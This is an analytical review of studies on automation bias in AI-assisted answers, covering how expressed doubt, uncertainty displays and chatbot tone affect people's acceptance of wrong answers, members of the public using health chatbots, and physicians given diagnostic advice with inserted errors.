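AI answers that expressed no doubt lowered people's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Half of those answers were wrong, so a more reliable search engine might not have the same effect. When half the answers expressed doubt in the first person, accuracy was nearly nine points higher than with answers that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt raised accuracy by four points, which was not statistically significant.

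The experiment is good evidence that first-person doubt helped, but it leaves open whether impersonal doubt is weaker, because the groups that saw the two kinds of doubt did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy.

### Right and wrong answers separately

The researchers also analysed the questions the system got right separately from those it got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not registered it in advance, and each group had only four questions.

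| Group | Same answer when the system was right | Same answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Plain AI answers | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |

People accepted 67% of the system's wrong answers when it expressed no doubt. They would probably have made the same mistakes about 35% of the time without the system, so about 32 percentage points are attributable to it. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, the share attributable to it fell by nearly half, to about 17 points, and people accepted no fewer of its right answers.

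The effect on individual answers was less favourable. The next table separates the answers that expressed doubt from those that didn't. One cell shows a range because the paper gives two slightly different figures for it.

| | Right answers accepted, no doubt | Right answers accepted, doubt | Wrong answers accepted, no doubt | Wrong answers accepted, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92–93% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
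| Impersonal group | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

Impersonal doubt had a larger effect than first-person doubt on the answers that included it. It lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 12. First-person doubt lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points and of right answers by 3 or 4.

The first-person group did better overall because its members were also more careful with answers that expressed no doubt. They accepted 56% of those answers when they were wrong, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group with plain answers. First-person doubt may have made people warier of the whole system.

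The questionnaire supports this. The first-person group was less willing to use the system in future, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal doubt. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This loss of trust is reasonable when a system gets half of its answers wrong, though developers may not welcome it.

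### Less searching and few clicks

The AI answers largely replaced people's own research. People without the AI said they based 92.9% of their answers on their own internet searches, compared with 19.1% for people who saw plain AI answers. The first figure is naturally high because people without the AI had little else to go on, but searching helped them on the questions the system got wrong. They answered 65% of those correctly, compared with 33% for people who saw the plain AI answers.

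The system didn't save time either. People with plain AI answers averaged 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.6 minutes for people without the AI. They spent some of the extra time reading the response and rating their confidence in it.

Expressing doubt restored only a little of the searching. In the first-person group, people searched for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Neither group that was shown doubt searched significantly more overall than the group whose answers expressed none.

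People could also check an answer by opening its sources. Across the three AI groups, people said they had relied on their own reading of the sources an estimated 75% to 86% of the time, but they clicked on a link only an estimated 3% to 7% of the time.

Much of this gap comes from the statistical method, which estimates what a typical participant would do on a typical question. In the impersonal group, 50 of the 94 people never clicked, 27 clicked on some questions, and 17 clicked on every question. The typical participant therefore almost never clicked, but the people who always clicked raised the simple average. By simple averages, people clicked on 31 to 35% of questions and said they had read the sources on 64 to 72%. The internet search figures of 92.9% and 19.1% come from the same method, so the simple averages there were probably less extreme.

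Even by the simple averages, people claimed to have read sources about twice as often as they opened them. Some may have misremembered or wanted to appear diligent. Others may have counted reading the list of links, since one participant wrote that a link title matching the AI's answer was enough to assume the answer was right. A matching title is a weak check. For example, Copilot wrongly stated that the drug spironolactone has FDA approval for acne, and its first source was a Bing search for "Spironolactone FDA acne".

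Eleven participants wrote that the system's doubt had prompted them to check its links, but the click records show no overall increase. In the impersonal group, people clicked links for 33% of questions when the answer expressed doubt and 32% when it didn't.

### Doubt that did not track errors

The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt gave no information about whether an answer was right. This let them measure how people react to the words alone, but it also meant that anyone who took the doubt seriously would have rejected right answers along with wrong ones. In the first-person group, accuracy was nearly the same on answers with doubt (75.7%) as on answers without it (73.6%).

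Doubt should be more useful when it appears mainly on wrong answers. If it appeared on every wrong answer and no right ones, and people reacted as the first-person group did, they would accept about 93% of the right answers but still accept 48% of the wrong ones. People might take doubt more seriously if they learned that it was reliable, but they could hardly learn this from eight questions with no feedback.

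The high error rate also makes the AI look worse than it would in ordinary use. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, those with plain AI answers would outperform those without AI once the system was right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person doubt on half the answers, the system would need to be right more than about 58% of the time. Both figures are rough, because a better system would make its mistakes on different questions. People may also check more carefully when asking about their own symptoms than when answering set questions for a fixed fee.

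### Whether newer models' doubt matches their accuracy

In real use, the model decides when to express doubt, and recent research suggests that it often expresses none when it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, asking each question both in a clear form and with a key detail missing. The models hedged, using words such as "might" or "I think", in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedges were still some indication of error, since 64% of answers with a hedge were wrong, compared with 40% of those without.

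The models were no better at signalling that they were guessing. One question was which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the incomplete version was only "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models requested clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. Their wrong answers to incomplete questions included hedges 27% of the time, not significantly more than the 22% for clear questions. The instructions were to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and leading commercial models may behave differently.

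In the search engine experiment, people were 8 to 15 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with an expression of doubt. If only a quarter of wrong answers come with one, the false acceptance rate across all wrong answers would fall by two to four points. This estimate doesn't count any general wariness that the doubt creates.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models also often used words such as "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using the same word would be. The researchers collected human ratings of 115 such phrases and used them to convert the phrases in models' answers into probabilities. In seven of eight tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems,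 they did worse than chance.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) similarly found that models rank these phrases in much the same order as people but give them higher probabilities. A patient could therefore be falsely reassured if a model describes a complication to which it gives a 30% chance as "unlikely" and the patient takes that to mean 15%. A patient who reads that a treatment will "possibly" help could also reject good advice that the model was fairly confident about.

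Readers could adjust for this if each model used words like "probably" consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new responses contradicted it. They then calculated the average confidence behind each phrase and checked how well it predicted the model's confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 11 points on questions from the same set and 26 on those from other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points. So even if a reader learns how much confidence a model's "probably" reflects in one subject, it may reflect a different amount in another.

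Numerical confidence may be more dependable. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only about six points on average on medical exam questions. Even a perfect match would not be enough to show which answers are wrong, because a model that is right 90% of the time could match its accuracy by stating 90% confidence in every answer.

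### How people respond to different forms of doubt

In an earlier experiment with trivia questions, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Doubt had a far larger effect than in the search engine experiment, possibly because the search engine gave a detailed, sourced answer after expressing doubt, which may have reassured people.

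Readers may not notice doubt when it is expressed mildly. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated how confident a chatbot sounded in 15 answers about symptoms such as chest pain and headaches. On a seven-point scale, the answers written to sound tentative averaged 5.0 and those written to sound confident averaged 4.9. One tentative answer, to a user with a headache and visual disturbance, included the words "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". The answers also differed in content and accuracy, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of wording.

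*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted the search engine experiment to test measures of the model's own uncertainty. The 192 participants, all American graduates, saw eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other three groups each saw a different kind of uncertainty score, either for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

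| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Showing a score for each word made people agree with the system more overall. The researchers suggest that the model's scores were too confident to help much. This is plausible because they did not select answers for which the scores were accurate.

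Scores for each reasoning step also led people to check less. People who saw them opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think the step-by-step display may have helped people judge the answer without leaving the page. But their judgments were no more accurate, so the display seems to have replaced some of their checking without making them better at catching errors.

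## Members of the public judging and using health advice

In the search engine experiment, people only had to decide between yes and no. A person who asks a chatbot about a cough or a bad headache usually gets several sentences of advice, and has to decide both whether to believe it and what to do. Some researchers study this by asking people to rate written advice, and the ratings suggest that people believe inaccurate advice nearly as readily as accurate advice. Others give people a medical problem and a chatbot, then score the decisions they make. In these studies, people often don't tell the chatbot about important symptoms, and often don't use its correct suggestions.

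### Rating written answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, a long-outdated OpenAI model, answer them too. Four practicing physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From their combined votes, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. The experiments used 30 questions with a doctor's answer, 30 with a high-accuracy AI answer and 30 with a low-accuracy one.

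Three hundred people took part, 100 in each of three experiments, and each person read ten question-and-answer pairs. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance.

In the second experiment, people imagined they were the patient and rated the answers without knowing where they came from. The table gives the averages for the 96 people who passed the screening. Validity was a yes-or-no question, and the other ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

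| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only eight percentage points below the high-accuracy ones, and were almost as willing to follow them. They rated the low-accuracy answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, though the differences were not statistically significant.

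The 87% is not quite a false acceptance rate, because a low-accuracy answer wasn't necessarily wrong. An answer got three points for each physician who voted "yes", two for each "maybe" and one for each "no", and it was classed as low-accuracy if it scored nine or fewer out of 12. Three "maybe" votes and one "yes" add up to nine, so an answer could be classed as low-accuracy without any physician calling it inaccurate.

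The physicians who set these labels also appear to have known that the answers came from an AI, which may have made them stricter. In a comparison by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, but ratings by six other physicians who didn't know the source showed no significant difference. Some answers labeled low-accuracy may therefore have been acceptable, and people who judged them valid may have been right.

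The doctors' answers are also a weak standard of comparison, because matching them doesn't show that an AI would do as well as a doctor in a consultation. They were online forum replies, averaging about 47 words, from doctors who hadn't examined the patient. Some were clumsily written, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers.

One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that a collapsed lung usually causes the condition and a drainage tube treats it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might improve it, "but this is not guaranteed". A patient could easily read that as sensible caution about whether the operation would work. Unlike the expressions of doubt in the search engine experiment, the phrase doesn't warn that the whole answer may be wrong.

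Ratings of willingness to follow advice, like ratings of trust, do not measure behavior. The participants also had no symptoms and nothing to lose. The ratings also do not show that people would have relied on the advice alone. After reading low-accuracy answers, people on average leaned toward looking for more information and seeking medical attention, and either step could expose the error. Shekar and colleagues treat the wish for medical attention as a possible harm because the visit might be unnecessary, but an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than an untreated illness.

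In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The label did not significantly affect their trust in the low-accuracy answers.

### A friendly tone and a button for checking

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* reports a preregistered experiment with 477 participants that tested whether a chatbot's conversational manner makes people more likely to trust false health information, and whether giving them a way to check it helps. McVerry (2026) reports in Penn State University's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, and the assistant's response included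 false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* reports that people found the assistant's false information more credible when they talked to a highly conversational version. Four of the eight versions were of this kind. They made small talk, remembered details and displayed their replies gradually, as if someone were typing. The other four gave instant, impersonal replies.

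Liao and Sundar explain this by the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The conversational tone weakened this assumption, and people with a weaker assumption trusted the assistant more. The researchers assigned the tone at random, so there is good evidence that it affected people's responses. Their explanation is less certain because it relies on a correlation between people's answers to different questions about the same assistant.

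The versions also differed in how people could check the information:

- One had no means of checking.
- One displayed only a cue that the information might be incorrect.
- One had a button that people had to press before they could continue.
- One had a button that people could press if they wanted to.

The cue alone did not reduce trust. People who pressed a button found the information less credible. Some of them had to press it, so the effect probably isn't just due to skeptical people choosing to check.

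When checking was optional, about half of the participants did it. McVerry puts the share at "nearly half", while a Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), gives the count as 61 of 122. That is more checking than in the search engine experiment, where people opened a link on about a third of the questions, but participants in this study needed to press only one prominent button in one conversation.

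Because the assistant gave false information in every version, the experiment shows that checking can lower the credibility of false claims, but not whether it makes people better at telling true claims from false ones. The main measures were also ratings of trust and credibility, so someone who finds the claim about ginger slightly more believable when a friendly chatbot makes it may still have no intention of giving up chemotherapy.

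### Using a chatbot to decide what to do

Surveys of what people have done with health advice depend on respondents' memory and honesty. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed its advice, and only 12 had checked the information against another source. Chatbot users were less likely to follow the advice, and less likely to check it, than users of search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The survey could not establish how much of the advice was wrong.

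An experiment can, if doctors have agreed on the right decision beforehand. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios in which they had to imagine themselves as the patient. There were ten scenarios, based on conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Three doctors revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. Participants chose from five options:

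- looking after themselves at home
- seeing a general practitioner (GP) at a routine appointment
- getting urgent primary care
- going to a hospital emergency department
- calling an ambulance

Participants also named the medical conditions they considered relevant to their choice. Four other doctors had read the scenarios and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions.

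Each participant completed up to two scenarios. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three chatbots or to a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site.

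Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

| Model working alone | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

People who used these models did much worse at naming conditions. No more than 34.5% of the responses in any of the three groups included a relevant condition. The control group did significantly better, and its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

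People found it a little easier to choose the right course of action, and did so 43% of the time across all four groups, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Using a chatbot made no significant difference. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous in an emergency than overestimating it.

### Where the right suggestions were lost

The researchers searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots mentioned. Their figures let readers trace the right answers from the chatbot to the participant's final response.

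| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot's side of a conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final response | Under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points were lost between the first stage and the second, partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked.

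How people phrased their questions probably contributed too. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for the relevant conditions. Participants could ask whatever they liked, and several asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress. A chatbot can answer such a question without mentioning the relevant condition.

The chatbots also made mistakes that the participants had not caused. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single phrase that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". Elsewhere in the study, two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which can kill within hours, and got opposite advice. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was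 told to lie down in a dark room.

At least another 34 points were lost between the second stage and the third, because people left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. More than half of the unsuccessful responses therefore followed a conversation in which the chatbot had made a correct suggestion. Some people, paid £2.25, may not have bothered to list everything they had considered, even though wrong conditions didn't count against them. Someone who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have succeeded about 69% of the time, twice as often as the participants did.

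It is harder to say how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' lists and about 1.46 were not. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the doctors' lists and about 0.82 were not. If all the wrong conditions participants listed came from the chatbot, they accepted roughly 56% of its wrong suggestions, but the figure is lower if they thought of some themselves. The doctors' lists may also have left out a few reasonable possibilities, so some suggestions counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

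The percentages of correct conditions are a better guide to people's judgment. Of the conditions the chatbot suggested, 34.0% were correct, so participants picking among them at random would have been right about 34% of the time. Their actual choices were right 38.7% of the time, which is only slightly better, so they were not very good at telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones.

False acceptance therefore accounts for part of the loss, but it can't be cleanly separated from the rest. A person can reject a right suggestion while accepting a wrong one. A person who describes only half of their symptoms may also get a wrong suggestion that is reasonable given what they told the chatbot. Accepting it is still a false acceptance, but judging the answer better might not have prevented it, because the person would have had to know which symptom to mention.

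These figures concern medical conditions. Bean and colleagues don't report how often, during conversations, the chatbots gave the right advice about what to do, so readers can't tell how many people followed wrong advice and how many disregarded right advice. Trusting the chatbots more would not always have helped, because Llama 3 chose the wrong course of action more than half the time even when given the full scenario.

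A few participants explained how they judged the chatbot's suggestions. One relied on them because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some information and later used it to test the suggestions, which is a real check but leaves the chatbot with less information at the start. Some participants also noticed the chatbot going wrong and steered the conversation back.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

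Developers usually test models' medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded with the corresponding scenario.

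The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, so a developer who relied on them would have missed much of the problem. The simulated patients' results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

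An OpenAI spokesperson objected that an earlier study, apparently the one by Bean and colleagues, used an older version of ChatGPT, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). This is a fair objection to an experiment from 2024, and today's models would very likely do better when working through the scenarios without a user, especially in choosing a course of action. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could have raised that figure by only about five points.

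To help people more, a newer chatbot would need to ask about symptoms they leave out and make its most important suggestion hard to overlook. Newer models may well do both. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them will also do better. They recommend that developers test chatbots with real users before releasing them for medical advice.

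### How many errors chatbots supply

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 measured how often chatbots make errors, not how often people accept them. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each in February 2025. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. They worded the questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice, for example by asking which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. They also used the free versions, according to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*. AI companies argue that such questions are unrealistic, but the lead researcher, Nick Tiller, replied that people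 who already believe in a treatment do ask about it this way.

In another test, which WYSU reported in March 2026, ChatGPT's advice understated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. One hypothetical patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and was close to respiratory failure, but the advice did not direct the patient to an emergency department. Girish Nadkarni, a doctor at Mount Sinai who worked on the study, said that ChatGPT handled textbook emergencies correctly but had more trouble with complicated cases in which timing mattered. OpenAI responded that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT.

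Newer chatbots make fewer errors on ordinary questions in some subjects, though the results differ between products. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury from four chatbots. Eight answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers found no such errors in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity, and judged none of the 44 potentially harmful. Eleven answers per chatbot about one injury are weak evidence of how often any of them is wrong on other medical questions.

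A patient who tries to check an answer may also find that its references don't exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested answers about a common skin condition and found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

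## Doctors given diagnoses with errors inserted

Doctors should be better able to catch a chatbot's mistakes than patients who don't know which symptoms matter, but research on older systems found that expertise helps only partly. In a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation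 in Health Care*, hospitals can reduce automation bias but can't reliably eliminate it.

Two randomized trials in Pakistan have since tested how doctors respond to advice from language models. One measured how much wrong advice lowers the performance of doctors trained to use AI, and the other tested a warning meant to help doctors notice wrong advice.

### Wrong advice in three cases out of six

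Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned the earlier trial in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports its results. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six vignettes. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

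For each case, the physicians could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, conventional sources, or both. The researchers offered half of the physicians the original recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. They intended the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but recognizable to a trained doctor.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives the points for each case.

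| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three leading diagnoses | 1 for each plausible diagnosis |
| Findings that support or oppose each diagnosis | 1 for each correct response |
| Most likely diagnosis | 18 for the best answer, 9 for a reasonable alternative |
| Up to three next steps | 1 for each correct step, 0.5 if partly correct |

The diagnostic reasoning score is the percentage of available points that a physician earned. If each of the three diagnoses allows one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum is 30 points, and the most likely diagnosis accounts for 60% of those points.

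The researchers originally planned to give that diagnosis much less weight. When they registered the trial with the AEA RCT Registry in April 2025, the best answer earned only two points, about 9% of the total on the same reading. The registry entry with the new weights lists the trial as still recruiting, so the researchers probably changed the weights before they had results. The change makes medical sense, because a doctor who reasons well but settles on the wrong disease will often choose the wrong treatment. It also means the trial's two outcomes, the reasoning score and the score for the most likely diagnosis, measure much the same thing.

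| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences, which come from a statistical model, are larger than the simple differences of 11.6 and 14.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the most likely diagnosis is 10.0 to 26.6 points. For the reasoning score, the preprint reports an interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points. With only 22 physicians in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

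If the maximum was 30 points, physicians earned about 77% of the points for everything except the most likely diagnosis when the advice was error-free, and 69% when it was altered. The errors therefore seem to have affected the most likely diagnosis about twice as much as the rest of the answer. With the weights from April, the simple difference in reasoning scores would have been about eight points instead of 11.6.

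### From scores to an acceptance rate

These scores don't measure how often physicians accepted wrong advice. The 73.3% and 76.1% are averages over all six cases, but physicians in the group with errors received wrong advice on only three. Physicians could also ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, so the rest could not have accepted a wrong recommendation.

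The 76.1% score is very close to the share of cases that physicians diagnosed correctly, although a reasonable alternative earned half credit. The scores varied almost as much as they would have if every answer had earned full marks or nothing, so only about 1% of answers can have earned half credit. If every physician finished all six cases, those with error-free advice made roughly 119 correct diagnoses out of 132, and those with the altered advice made roughly 100.

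The second group therefore missed about 19 more diagnoses. If the inserted errors didn't affect the other cases, all 19 were among the 66 with wrong advice, and the errors made physicians miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have made in about 29% of those 66. If it is also true that 70% of the physicians read the advice on every case and the rest never did, the readers would have seen about 46 wrong recommendations and missed the diagnosis because of the error in 41% of those cases.

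The false acceptance rate could be higher than 41%, because physicians may also have accepted wrong advice on cases they would have misdiagnosed without it. They would have misdiagnosed about six of the 66 cases if they erred as often as the group given error-free advice. Counting those gives 25 out of 46, or just over half. The true rate could fall outside this range if physicians opened the advice on only some cases, or if some of the errors concerned a detail other than the diagnosis. Still, the trial suggests physicians accepted a large share of the errors they read, which is not obvious from the headline score of 76.1%.

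### Harm from wrong advice or loss of good advice

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice at all. The difference between its two groups combines two effects:

Score with right advice − score with wrong advice = (score with right advice − score with no advice) + (score with no advice − score with wrong advice)

The first bracket is the help that physicians lose when the advice isn't right. Only the second is harm compared with working unaided.

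An earlier trial by the same team suggests that doctors could lose a large benefit when the AI's answers contain errors. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training completed a similar exercise. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional sources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points.

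In the trial with inserted errors, an average difference of 14.0 points over six cases implies an average of about 28 points on the three altered cases. If correct advice raised scores as much as it did in the earlier trial, losing it would account for nearly all of that difference. Physicians who received wrong advice would then have scored about as well as physicians who received none.

American results suggest the opposite. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If correct advice raises scores by only two points, almost all of the 28-point difference would be harm from wrong advice. Both comparisons are uncertain because the physicians, cases and scoring may all have differed between studies.

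A misdiagnosis is just as bad for the patient if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. But a hospital deciding whether to introduce such a system needs to know how doctors perform without it, which a trial could have measured by including a third group who worked without the system.

### Training as a safeguard

All of the physicians had 20 hours of AI training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have accepted more of the errors.

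The course in the team's earlier trial also lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognize AI mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. GPT-4o alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points. But the physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seemed to have missed. The trial doesn't show whether the physicians learned to improve on the model's answers from the course or from practicing medicine.

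Some medical schools are trying to teach students about AI's limits before clinical training begins. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. According to the paper, there has been little research on automation bias among students at this stage.

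To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign it and then give trained and untrained doctors the same wrong advice. They would also need to include correct advice, because a course that only made doctors more suspicious would lead them to reject more correct advice too.

A general course may have limited results. It can teach doctors which mistakes language models commonly make, but they still have to notice when a particular recommendation is wrong, under time pressure and with a plausible explanation on the screen.

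### A traffic light for each recommendation

In their next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that changes with the recommendation. They gave six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training. This time, both groups received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw the warning.

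The warning had two parts. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to remind physicians that the model can be wrong. Below that, next to the recommendation, the panel showed a percentage and a colored light specific to that case.

The trial's registered design, available on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, explains how the light works. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate how confident they are in the recommendation. The system then takes the average:

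Average confidence = (Claude's rating + Gemini's rating + GPT-5.1's rating) ÷ 3

| Light | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical test questions |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions is 80%, and the three models give confidence ratings of 95%, 95% and 40%. The average is about 77%, so the light is red. If the lowest rating is 60% instead, the average is about 83% and the light is orange. When two models are 95% confident, the third model's rating must be below 50% for the light to turn red. The average can therefore hide a low rating from the only model that detected the mistake.

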